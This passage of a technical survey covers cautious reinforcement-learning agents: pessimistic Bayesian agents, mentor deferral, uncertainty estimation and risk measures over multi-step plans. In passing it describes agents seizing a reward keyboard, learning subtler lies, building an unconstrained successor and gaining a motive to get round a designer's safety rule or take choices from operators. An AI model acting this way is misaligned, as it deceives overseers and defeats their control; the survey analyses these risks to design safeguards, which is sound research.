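where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the twin as a fraction of that. Suppose the true environment starts with a weight of 1%, and the twin is a thousandth as likely. A 99% guarantee then requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the agent starts work with better beliefs. If this raised the weight of the true environment to nearly 1, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough.

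Even then, the agent has to account for a great many far-fetched models. It defers to the mentor if, for every plan, at least one of these models predicts no reward. The self-sufficiency theorem shows that the agent can't keep deferring frequently forever, but it gives no timescale, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general. An agent with a β high enough for safety could therefore defer for its entire useful life.

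A less extreme β might be enough to prevent some important failures. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards into a keyboard. In one world-model the rewards depend on the operator's satisfaction, and in another they depend only on what is typed, whoever types it. An agent that maximises the mean might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimist that keeps both models expects little reward from this, because under the first model seizing the keyboard would upset the operator. Both models fit ordinary experience, so an agent with a moderate β may keep both. Cohen and Hutter use a similar argument to motivate pessimism, but they don't present it as a settled result.

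The agent is also impractical to run, because it has to compare a huge number of world-models with its whole history and then plan in every model it keeps. Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only when the models are very simple, and they hope that approximations will preserve its behaviour.

### Simpler versions

Bernardi, Reber and colleagues (2021) developed one approximation with Cohen's advice and report on it in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. Instead of world-models, their agent keeps a distribution over the expected return of each action in each state, and acts on a quantile below the median. This distribution describes the agent's ignorance about a mean, unlike the learned quantiles described earlier, which describe how returns vary by chance.

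The agent was tested in a small grid with cliffs around the edge, where stepping over meant zero reward forever. It stopped asking for help, earned more than a mentor that moved randomly but safely, and never fell. This shows the idea can work, but a random mentor is easy to beat, and in a small grid an agent can get to know every square. The project's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the tested version as finished, a neural network version as in progress, and a faithful version of the original agent as on hold.

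In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes a way to train larger systems. An adversary learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model does. The agent then trains inside this world-model, where it can try new actions harmlessly. Giving the adversary more freedom to depart from the best fit makes the agent more pessimistic.

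Suppose that people have punished every lie in the training data. The most likely world-model may be one in which people punish only the lies they notice, so an agent that maximised mean return could learn to lie more subtly. But the adversary can choose a model in which every lie leads to punishment, since this fits the data equally well, and subtle lies then earn no reward in training. The same reasoning applies to an agent that might tamper with its feedback.

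The argument depends heavily on the data. If people missed a few lies and rewarded them, a model that punishes every lie no longer fits the data. The adversary also has to find the relevant model among a vast number of others, which is a hard search problem.

The post extends the idea to a security system in which an AI guards a diamond and a second model, the reporter, must report whether the diamond is still there. A reporter trained on human judgements might learn either to report the AI's information about the diamond or to predict what a person watching the video would think. A clever thief could fool the second kind. Cohen suggests training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works if at least one reports the AI's information, although a single faulty reporter can cause a false alarm.

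Too much pessimism would stop the agent from acting at all, since the adversary could find a bad outcome for any action. Cohen proposes adding examples of safe behaviour to the data and being pessimistic only about certain questions. An agent could be pessimistic about whether it is lying but neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If the agent still does too little, Cohen considers the failure graceful rather than catastrophic. This is true of a system that can safely do nothing, but less true of one that people depend on to act.

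### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution from an agent that maximises mean return, by widening the range of outcomes it considers possible. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes world-models in which rewards can be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

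Suppose L is 999, and a familiar plan gives a reward of 0.8 at every step. A new plan gives −999 at every step with probability p, and 1 at every step otherwise. Its mean reward per step is 1 − 1,000p, so the agent prefers it only if p is below 1 in 5,000.

The agent hands control to a mentor in two situations:

- If the expected value of its best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 999, this happens whenever even the best plan has at least a 0.2% probability of giving −999 forever.
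- At random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a mentor takes over for a number of steps that grows slowly with t. This is how the agent finds out what its mentors can do.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. On average, the number of exceptions in the first T steps is of order at most T^(2/3+ε), for any ε above 0. If the number were exactly T^(2/3), exceptions would make up 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. The result for the 2020 agent covered only one mentor and gave no such rate.

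However, the agent would take a long time to become independent. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, random handovers alone would give the mentors about 70% of the decisions around step one million and 26% around step one billion. At one step per second, a billion steps take almost 32 years.

The safety result concerns simple events. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can check whether an event has just happened. If

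L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is the same constant for every event, the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. The reason is similar to the argument about the twin. A short program that detects the event can be turned into a short description of a world where the event leads to −L forever, and the agent's prior favours worlds with short descriptions.

A larger L also helps prevent the agent from repeating an event that a mentor has caused once by accident. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent leaves at least the first 36 occurrences of the event to its mentors. When a catastrophic event of this kind first happens, a mentor takes over immediately and can shut the agent down.

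This protection weakens the agent's performance guarantee. One term in the performance bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), so with L = 999 the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the agent needs and multiplies this number of steps by about 64. A real agent might do far better than its worst-case bound, but Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that only experiments can show whether a useful balance between protection and performance exists.

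Novelty in this sense also differs from what people would find unusual. Step 1,048,576 is easy to single out because it is 2²⁰, so with a large enough L the agent calls a mentor at that step even if nothing else has changed. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve an outcome that requires superhuman skill no mentor has.

The agent is not computable, although Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

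### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Benjamin Plaut and colleagues use unfamiliarity as the warning sign, without Bayesian beliefs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities.

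The main assumption is local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the change in the probability of catastrophe is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same response.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero as T grows, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The other action's risk of catastrophe is zero at the edges of the section and 1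 in 20,000 in the middle, with an average of 1 in 40,000.

An agent that takes a million steps and asks its mentor 1,000 times has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to hundreds of thousands of mistakes. Each mistake is almost harmless, but together they reduce the agent's chance of surviving to about 1 in 77,000.

The results are much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary prediction task, where mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. It predicts the mentor's action from past answers, then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. As T grows, the share of steps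 on which it asks and its total added risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor both approach zero.

An agent should earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. They prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent that can ask a mentor earns an average reward per step that approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. This holds even if there are infinitely many states and the agent never gets a second attempt.

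Their standard is also stricter than the one in Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Cohen and Hutter make the comparison from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects could still pass. In Cohen and Hutter's design, only the result about precedent guards against ruin.

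The improvement can be extremely slow when situations are complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T steps, ignoring constant factors. After a billion steps, the bound is about 0.6% for n = 1 but 39% for n = 10, and reaching 1% with n = 10 would take 10⁴⁴ steps.

The agent also needs a reliable way to measure similarity. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, two spots of almost the same size would need different responses, and a measure based on size alone would be dangerous. The algorithm only needs a way to detect unfamiliar situations, not a full description of what makes situations similar, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that even detecting them is difficult.

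### When the mentor is unsafe or unavailable

None of these guarantees makes an agent safer than its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor may have the same chance. The risk may also increase during use, because the mentor has to take over in a situation that the agent created. A surgeon who always operates safely might still not know how to finish an operation that a machine began in an unfamiliar way. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI at all where no such mentor exists.

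According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible return if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The mentor would then need to be cautious but not especially skilled. However, the result covers only a finite number of states and possible environments.

Mentors can also be too expensive or too slow to consult. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act instead of asking for help. Declining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and behaves unpredictably elsewhere. If every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would give a positive reward, so it cannot keep its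 regret low. The approach also requires declining to be safe, which is true for a diagnostic program that can refuse to give an answer but not for a car travelling at speed.

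## Chance in the world or ignorance in the agent

A mentor can make up for what an agent doesn't know, but can't remove the randomness from an action that fails by chance. If a risky action has a 2% probability of failure, the return distribution for a single choice is the same whether that probability comes from chance in the world or from the agent's ignorance. The distributions differ when the agent takes the action repeatedly.

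### Fifty risky actions

Suppose an agent must decide in advance to take either the sure action 50 times or the risky action 50 times. If the risky action has an independent 2% chance of failing each time, the probability of no failures is 36%, of one 37%, of two 19%, of three 6% and of more than three 2%. Three failures give a total of 47 × 16 − 3 × 200 = 152, which is the 5% quantile. If the 2% is instead the agent's credence that the risky action always fails, the total is 800 with probability 98% and −10,000 with probability 2%.

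| Total over 50 choices | Mean | 5% quantile | 1% quantile | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure action | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Risky action, chance | 584 | 152 | −64 | 59 |
| Risky action, ignorance | 584 | 800 | −10,000 | −3,520 |

The mean is the same in both cases. An agent that acts on the 5% quantile of the total refuses the risky action if the 2% is chance but takes it if the 2% is ignorance, even though the possible loss is far larger under ignorance. An agent that acts on CVaR refuses in both cases.

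An agent that looks only one step ahead cannot tell the cases apart. The 5% quantile for a single step is 16 for the risky action and 10 for the sure action. The agent therefore keeps taking the risky action, even when the 5% quantile for the whole run is only 152.

Independent failures average out over many choices, but a false model is wrong every time the agent uses it. If the 2% reflects the agent's ignorance rather than chance in the world, the agent still has a 2% probability of losing a million over 5,000 choices.

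### What a single trial is worth

Ignorance does less harm if the agent can change course, because one trial of the risky action reveals which model is true. An agent that tries it once and switches to the sure action if it fails gets 800 with probability 0.98 and −200 + 49 × 10 = 290 otherwise. The mean is about 790 and the CVaR at 5% is 596, so even a cautious agent should make the trial.

This changes if the loss of 200 destroys the agent. The trial then has a CVaR of 400, so an agent that acts on CVaR prefers the sure action, while one that acts on the mean still makes the trial. If the outcome is a matter of chance, even the agent that acts on the mean starts with the sure action, because it would face the risk of destruction again with every choice.

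### Telling the two apart

Engineers commonly measure ignorance by the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of neural networks that they train separately from different random starting points. If each network also predicts how widely outcomes vary, the total variance splits into two parts, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

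The first part of the variance estimates chance and the second estimates ignorance. If every network predicts that the risky action has a 2% failure rate, the total variance is about 914, all of it in the first part. The total is the same if 98 of 100 networks predict a return of 16 with certainty and the other two predict −200 with certainty, but then all of it is in the second part.

A small ensemble can easily miss a rare possibility. If the networks are like random draws from the agent's beliefs, there is an 82% chance that none of the networks in an ensemble of ten predicts the loss.

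In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) used both measures to control a simulated truck at a junction with poor visibility. They trained ten networks to learn the quantiles of the return, and added a fixed random function to each network's output so that the ten would disagree about situations unlike the training data. If the estimate of either chance or ignorance exceeded a threshold, the truck stopped before the junction if it still could.

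In dense traffic, a strict threshold on chance alone prevented all collisions, but the truck took 71 seconds on average to cross. With a looser threshold, it crossed in 47 seconds and collided in 0.3% of runs. Adding a threshold on ignorance to the looser one eliminated these collisions and raised the crossing time to only 49 seconds.

Hoel and colleagues also tested an agent that estimated only its own ignorance. They trained it with cars travelling at up to 15 metres per second, then tested it with cars travelling at up to 25. The agent collided much more often as the cars got faster if it had no threshold. A strict threshold almost eliminated collisions, but the agent ran out of time more often.

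### When all the models are wrong together

Like the reward models discussed earlier, the networks in an ensemble can share a mistake, and the ensemble may then count it as chance. Suppose an action always returns 16, but every network predicts 10. Each prediction misses by 6, so each network learns a variance of 36. The ensemble then attributes a variance of 36 to chance and none to ignorance, although the return never varies.

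Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general flaw, because no method of this type can check for a shared error against the truth. In their demonstration, an ensemble was trained to fit a curve that was steep and almost free of noise at one end. The training method favoured smooth curves, so all the networks missed the steep part, and the ensemble's estimates there were high for noise and low for ignorance.

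Networks may also agree where they have little relevant data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks of one common type converged to nearly the same function from different starting points, and kept agreeing when conditions changed and their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns of the same problem in networks that stand in for engineering simulations. Young proved that disagreement can shrink to zero under ideal training while the agent's ignorance stays the same. Ensembles are still the standard other methods have to beat, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

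An agent that is cautious about total variance has some protection against mislabelled errors, while one that is cautious only about ignorance has none. This is because the total includes the 36 whether it is labelled as chance or as ignorance.

One remedy is to compare each new input directly with the training data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the training data is similar to an input, and treats a wider range of probabilities as plausible when there is less. In one test, the method assigned more uncertainty to an unfamiliar image than to a familiar one 93.1% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the best of six other methods. It measures similarity using features that a network has learned, so it could miss differences that those features don't capture.

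### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) want an agent to be cautious only about what it does not know. They argue that aversion to chance is the wrong tool for unfamiliar situations, because it steers an agent away from all random outcomes, including those it understands well.

In their first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit, which earns 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. The rewards involve no chance, but the researchers do not mark any action as safe, so the agent has to learn from experience that the eleventh always earns 0.25.

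The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards from 60,000 images of digits. The agent repeatedly draws 20 of these networks at random and improves its policy against the one that predicts the lowest reward for that policy. This "1-of-20" rule approximates acting on CVaR at 5% of the distribution that describes the agent's beliefs about its reward.

The agent then saw pictures of clothing and letters, with no feedback. Under the 1-of-20 rule, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. An agent that ignored its uncertainty asked for help with about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters. The cautious agent asked for help with less than 2% of the familiar digits, and the letters it treated as digits were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z.

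These results depend on finding the worst networks separately for each picture. When the agent instead chose the networks that were worst on average across all the pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of the clothing and at most 6% of the letters. A network that predicts a low reward for one shoe may predict a high reward for another, so averaging hides much of the disagreement.

The agent also needs enough experience to recognise a safe action. With noisy rewards and only 1% of the digits, the networks did not learn that asking for help is reliably rewarded, and the 1-of-20 rule did not make the agent more cautious. The rule did make the agent more cautious when the networks had 10% of the digits.

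In another version, the agent could not ask for help, and it gained more for naming a higher digit if correct but lost more if wrong. Naming a 9 gained 10 or lost 1.22, while naming a 0 gained 1 or lost 0.22. A random guess had the same mean return whichever digit the agent named. When shown clothing, the more cautious agents chose lower digits.

In the last task, a simple driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but also on the road in the test. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed.

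The experiments show that caution can emerge without a list of safe actions, but they leave out much of what makes real decisions hard. The agent had an exact model of how its actions would change its situation and was uncertain only about rewards. The designers also influenced how often it asked for help by setting the reward for asking. With a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.25, it asked for help with nearly all the unfamiliar pictures.

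### One measure for both

A taxi passenger who arrives late may not care whether the cause was unexpected traffic or an unlucky series of red lights. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) use a similar example in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* to argue for guarding against both with a single measure. Their agent maximises the CVaR of its total return, accounting for its beliefs about the environment and how they will change as it learns.

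The adversary in the second definition of CVaR can now increase the probability of bad models, of bad luck within each model, or both, as long as the two factors multiply to no more than the usual limit. At the 5% level, where the limit is 20, it could make a bad model four times as likely and a bad sequence of events within that model five times as likely.

The researchers tested the method on a six-round betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units and does not know its chance of winning. It estimates a 10/11 chance of winning a bet, but the true chance might be much lower. If it planned as though the chance were exactly 10/11, it would calculate a 0.8% chance of losing its first two bets. Under its actual beliefs, that chance is 5%, because losing the first bet suggests that the odds are bad.

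An agent that planned to maximise CVaR at 3% using the average odds lost everything in the worst 3% of games. Rigter and colleagues' agent kept an average of 9.98 in its worst 3% of games, but it averaged only 10 across all games, so it gained almost nothing from betting.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, so this method suits only small problems. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) presents a later method, 1R2R, which learns from a fixed dataset and applies the risk measure at each step instead of to the total. It draws possible next states from an ensemble of models and trains more on the bad ones. Bad states can come from noise in the environment or from disagreement between the models, and 1R2R treats both sources alike.

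The table shows the results of removing parts of 1R2R on two tasks with random outcomes: exchanging currency before a deadline and choosing doses of HIV drugs for a simulated patient.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, mean | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| One model instead of an ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| No risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

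In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the average of the worst 10% of results, while the ensemble made little difference, so most of the danger probably came from chance. The HIV results varied too much between training runs to support a firm conclusion. In robot tasks with no randomness, the danger came from errors in the models, and removing either risk aversion or the ensemble made training unstable on some datasets.

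### Separate settings

Merging the two kinds of uncertainty makes an agent less cautious than guarding against each in turn. Suppose both follow normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 3 for chance and 4 for ignorance. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is 5, and the CVaR at 10% is 8.8 below the mean. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) instead applies one risk measure within each model and another across the models. With CVaR at 10% for both, the result is 12.3 below the mean, of which 5.3 is for chance and 7.0 for ignorance.

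A designer can also set the two levels independently. If the level for chance is 100%, the agent takes the mean within each model and is cautious only across models, as in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

Eriksson and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of motorway driving. Agents that were cautious about both chance and their own ignorance crashed 341 times on average during training. Agents that were cautious only about chance crashed 646 times, and neutral agents crashed 617 times, so caution about chance alone gave no clear benefit during training.

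Löhr and colleagues also use two settings, the CVaR level and a threshold for how well a probability must fit the data to count as plausible. In their driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous squares and leads to a crash on about 27% of drives, but has a better mean than a safe detour. An agent that maximised its mean under the best estimate always took the short route. One that maximised CVaR under that estimate took it as long as the data contained no crash. An agent that maximised CVaR under the worst plausible probabilities never crashed, however little data it had.

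In the running example, suppose an agent knows that the risky action can lose 200, but has taken it n times without such a loss. Under the same approach, it treats a failure probability p as plausible if the probability of that record, (1 − p)ⁿ, is at least 0.05. After 20 trials, any p up to 13.9% is plausible. An agent that assumes the highest plausible p prefers the risky action after 107 trials without a loss if it acts on the mean, and after 2,156 if it acts on CVaR at 5%.

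Once both agents have enough data to know that p is 2%, the first takes the risky action and the second still refuses, because more data reduces only caution about ignorance. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) derive a similar result for sequences of decisions. They show that an agent averse to ignorance underestimates returns, but by less as data accumulates.

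A designer might want an agent to be optimistic about what it doesn't know but cautious about chance, as in *OVD-Explorer*. In *Feeling Optimistic?*, Beard, Butts and Gu (2023) value an action by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected returns among plausible models. In simulated path planning, cautious weights worked well when the agent had good information, but optimistic weights did better when each sample revealed little. Optimistic weights, like other forms of optimistic exploration, require an agent that can survive its mistakes.

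### Evidence that would justify separate settings

In principle, an agent that can work out the return distribution of a whole run doesn't need a separate setting for ignorance. That distribution already accounts for a false model failing every time and for the value of finding this out early. The case for separate settings is that few agents can do this calculation and their beliefs may be unreliable. The truck and motorway experiments support using both kinds of information, but they don't compare separate settings with a single measure of the whole run's return.

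A direct test would use pairs of tasks like the two versions of the 50 choices, where each action has the same return distribution in both tasks but the risk comes from chance in one and ignorance in the other. Researchers could tune an agent with one setting and an agent with two to earn the same mean return across both tasks, then count each agent's disasters. Fewer disasters for the agent with two settings would be good evidence for separate settings. But if an agent that applied one measure to the whole run did equally well, the second setting would only be making up for short-sighted planning.

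Researchers should repeat the test with an error that all the models share. An agent with separate settings might then mistake its ignorance for chance and take risks that an agent with a single measure would avoid.

Neither test covers a single irreversible choice, where the agent can't learn and the two tasks offer the same odds. The relevant evidence there is how often disasters happen when an agent estimates their probability at 2%. If they happen 2% of the time when the estimate comes from thousands of trials, but 10% of the time when it comes from a handful, the agent should be more cautious about estimates based on few trials.

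## Keeping to a cautious plan over many steps

An agent can know every probability exactly and still abandon a cautious plan partway through. A quantile or a CVaR summarises the distribution of total return given what the agent knows at one moment. When the agent learns how an early event turned out, that distribution changes, and the agent may choose a different action under the same rule at the same level.

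### A plan that reverses

Suppose an agent gets 100 with probability 0.8. Otherwise it must choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The agent acts on the 10% quantile of its total return.

Before it knows whether it will get the 100, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to gamble, its probability of ending up with 0 is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. This is below 10%, so the 10% quantile is 20. If it plans to take the sure 10, the 10% quantile is 10. The agent therefore plans to gamble.

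Now suppose the agent misses the 100. The gamble has a 30% chance of paying 0, so its 10% quantile is 0, and the sure 10 looks better. The agent drops its plan, even though it foresaw this situation and has learned nothing new about the gamble.

The agent can fix this by changing the level when it reaches the branch without the 100. At the start, the 10% level applied to all possible outcomes. That branch has a probability of 20%, so 10% of all outcomes is half of the branch, and the matching level is 0.1/0.2 = 50%. At that level the gamble is worth 20, and the agent keeps to its plan.

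Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, turned this repair into a general method. For each action, the agent assigns a level qᵢ to every state that might come next, where pᵢ is the probability of that state and τ is the current level:

Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ τ

The agent assigns a quantile level to each possible next state, choosing the levels that make the lowest of the resulting quantiles as high as possible. When it reaches one of those states, it continues with the level assigned there. The level tends to fall after good luck and rise after bad luck, so an agent that is doing badly becomes bolder.

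CVaR can also reverse a plan. At the 20% level, planning to gamble is worth 14 and planning to take the sure option is worth 10. Once the agent misses the 100, the gamble is worth 0 at the same level and the sure option is still worth 10. In this example, CVaR causes a reversal at every level between 12% and 60%. At the 20% level, the repair raises the level to 0.2/0.2 = 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. An agent that maximises expected utility never needs such a repair, because the 100 adds the same amount to the value of both plans.

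### Committing, re-deciding or going step by step

A static risk measure applies once, to the total return of a whole run. An agent that uses one can either commit to the plan that looked best at the start or choose again at every step using the original risk level. A dynamic risk measure applies at every step, working backwards from the last decision and replacing everything that follows each decision with a single number.

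In the example, a re-deciding agent and a step-by-step agent both end up taking the sure 10, but they differ in what they expect at the start. Suppose someone offers each agent a guaranteed 15 in place of the whole arrangement.

| Approach | Value at the start | Accepts the 15? | Choice if it misses the 100 | 10% quantile it really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 20 | No | Gamble | 20 |
| Re-decide | 20 | No | Sure 10 | 10 |
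| Step by step | 10 | Yes | Not reached | 15 |

The re-deciding agent does worst by its own standard. It turns down the 15 because of a plan that it will not carry out.

But commitment isn't always safest. Suppose the gamble loses 2,000,000 when it fails instead of paying 0. At the start, the probability of this loss is still 6%, so the committed agent still plans to gamble, and if it misses the 100, it accepts a 30% chance of the loss. The other two agents refuse the gamble. The committed agent accepts it mainly because the quantile ignores the size of the loss. An agent committed to CVaR at 20% plans to gamble only if the worst outcome is better than about −13.

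### How step-by-step caution adds up

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that a dynamic measure compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. Dynamic CVaR at 50%, for example, evaluates a plan as if every transition came from the worst half of the possibilities. Over ten independent steps, the probability of such a run is about 1 in 1,000.

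The effect is large in the running example. When the agent takes the risky action 50 times and its failures are independent, the total has a CVaR of 59 at the 5% level. The dynamic measure evaluates the choices step by step, and each contributes −70.4, for a total of −3,520. Because this measure does not account for independent risks averaging out, its result equals the CVaR the total would have if all 50 choices succeeded or failed together.

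*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) gives a small example of the same problem. With numbers filled in, an action returns 1 unless two things both go wrong, each independently with probability 20%; otherwise it returns 0. It therefore fails 4% of the time, and its CVaR at 10% is 0.6. A step-by-step agent calculates that if the first thing goes wrong, the chance of failure will be 20%, so the CVaR at that point will be 0. Because the agent has a 20% chance of reaching that point, it values the whole action at 0 and prefers a guaranteed 0.01.

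A dynamic measure can also be too optimistic. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 0 or faces a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 with probability 0.2. At the 50% level, the gamble alone has a CVaR of 20, so getting 0 counts as the worse result of the coin flip, and the dynamic CVaR of the whole arrangement is 0. But the worst half of all outcomes includes a 10% chance of losing 100, so the CVaR of the total is −20. Lim and Malik describe dynamic CVaR as hard to interpret because its value has no fixed relation to the risk of the run as a whole.

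### Exploitation and self-binding

A trader who knows how a re-deciding agent works can take its money. Suppose the agent acts on the 10% quantile and holds a contract that gives it the sure 10 if it does not get the 100.

1. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace the sure 10 with the gamble for a fee of 9. The 10% quantile of the new arrangement is 20 − 9 = 11, which is better than 10, so the agent pays.
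2. If the agent misses the 100, the trader offers to change the gamble back for another 9. The gamble now has a 10% quantile of −9, counting the first fee. Switching back leaves the agent with 10 − 18 = −8, so it pays again.

The agent ends up with −8 instead of 10 if it misses the 100, and with 91 instead of 100 if it doesn't, so it is worse off either way. In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng (2016) call re-deciding debatable because it can lead to such dominated results.

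An agent that foresees its reversal won't pay the first fee, since it will end up with the sure 10 anyway. But it would pay up to 10 for a device that forces it to gamble later. If it could rewrite its decision rule, it would replace the 10% level in that branch with 50%. If human operators were going to make the later choice by the 10% rule, the agent would have the same reason to take the choice away from them. A rule that a designer adds for safety can therefore give the agent a motive to get around that rule.

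One reply is to build in the commitment from the start, which the decision theorist Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Gilbert and Weng take this approach, and Armstrong's proposal to choose a policy for a whole life relies on the same idea. A committed agent gains nothing by binding itself. The usual objection is that the agent must later take an option that its own rule would rank lower if applied afresh. This is hard for people, who need willpower to do it, but a designer can store the adjusted level in the agent's memory. A harder problem is that the plan covers only situations the agent foresaw. In an unforeseen situation, the agent has no level to carry over, and it is re-deciding if it plans again from scratch at 10%.

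A step-by-step agent also resists the trader, because its ranking of the gamble and the sure 10 never changes. However, it still has the distortions described above. Gilbert and Weng mention a compromise in which the agent starts by picking a plan that is reasonably good both at the start and from every later point of view. In the example, this agent would have to weigh a gain of 10 in the quantile at the start against a loss of 10 later, and the quantile rule alone doesn't determine which matters more.

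A designer can avoid the choice by expressing the caution as an exponential utility function, which Howard and Matheson introduced to sequential decision problems in 1972. The agent is then cautious and never reverses a plan, but it loses the advantages of quantiles, such as needing only a ranking of outcomes.

### Methods that optimise the wrong quantity

Many published methods for cautious agents solve neither the static nor the dynamic problem. One common method learns the return distribution of every action and picks the action with the highest CVaR in each state. Dabney and colleagues proposed it in their 2018 paper on implicit quantile networks.

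Lim and Malik proved that this method can miss both the static and the dynamic optimum. Suppose the agent gets 1 with probability 0.8, and otherwise chooses between a sure 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. At the 10% level, the method picks the sure 0.01, since the gamble fails 20% of the time. The CVaR of the total is then 0.01. If the agent had gambled, only 4% of runs would have ended with 0, and the CVaR would have been 0.6. The method therefore misses the static optimum. In the earlier example with two things that can go wrong, it accepts the risk that a dynamic measure rejects, so it misses the dynamic optimum too.

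Chow and colleagues (2015) tried to adapt the changing-level repair to CVaR with a dynamic program that tracks a risk level between 0 and 1, and many later methods build on it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this program can give the wrong answer however finely it divides the levels. In their counterexample, a fair coin puts the agent in one of two states. The first offers a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and pays 100 with probability 0.6. The second always pays 10. At the 50% level, taking the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and gambling gives −14. The program returns 4, which no plan achieves.

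The error comes from the adversary in the second definition of CVaR, who shifts probability towards bad outcomes. The agent must choose its plan before the adversary responds, but the program reverses this order. If the adversary shifts all the probability to the first state, the sure 0 yields 0, but the program has the agent respond by gambling, which would then be worth 40. Against an agent that can always respond, the adversary does best by putting 60% of the probability on the first state, which gives the value of 4. Both actions then look equally good, so an agent that follows the program might gamble and get −14.

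The quantile version doesn't have this flaw. The agent chooses both the actions and the levels to raise its quantile, so the order of the two choices makes no difference. Hau and colleagues corrected how Li and colleagues handled cases where several numbers qualify as the quantile, as with the long shot at 90%, and then confirmed that this decomposition works.

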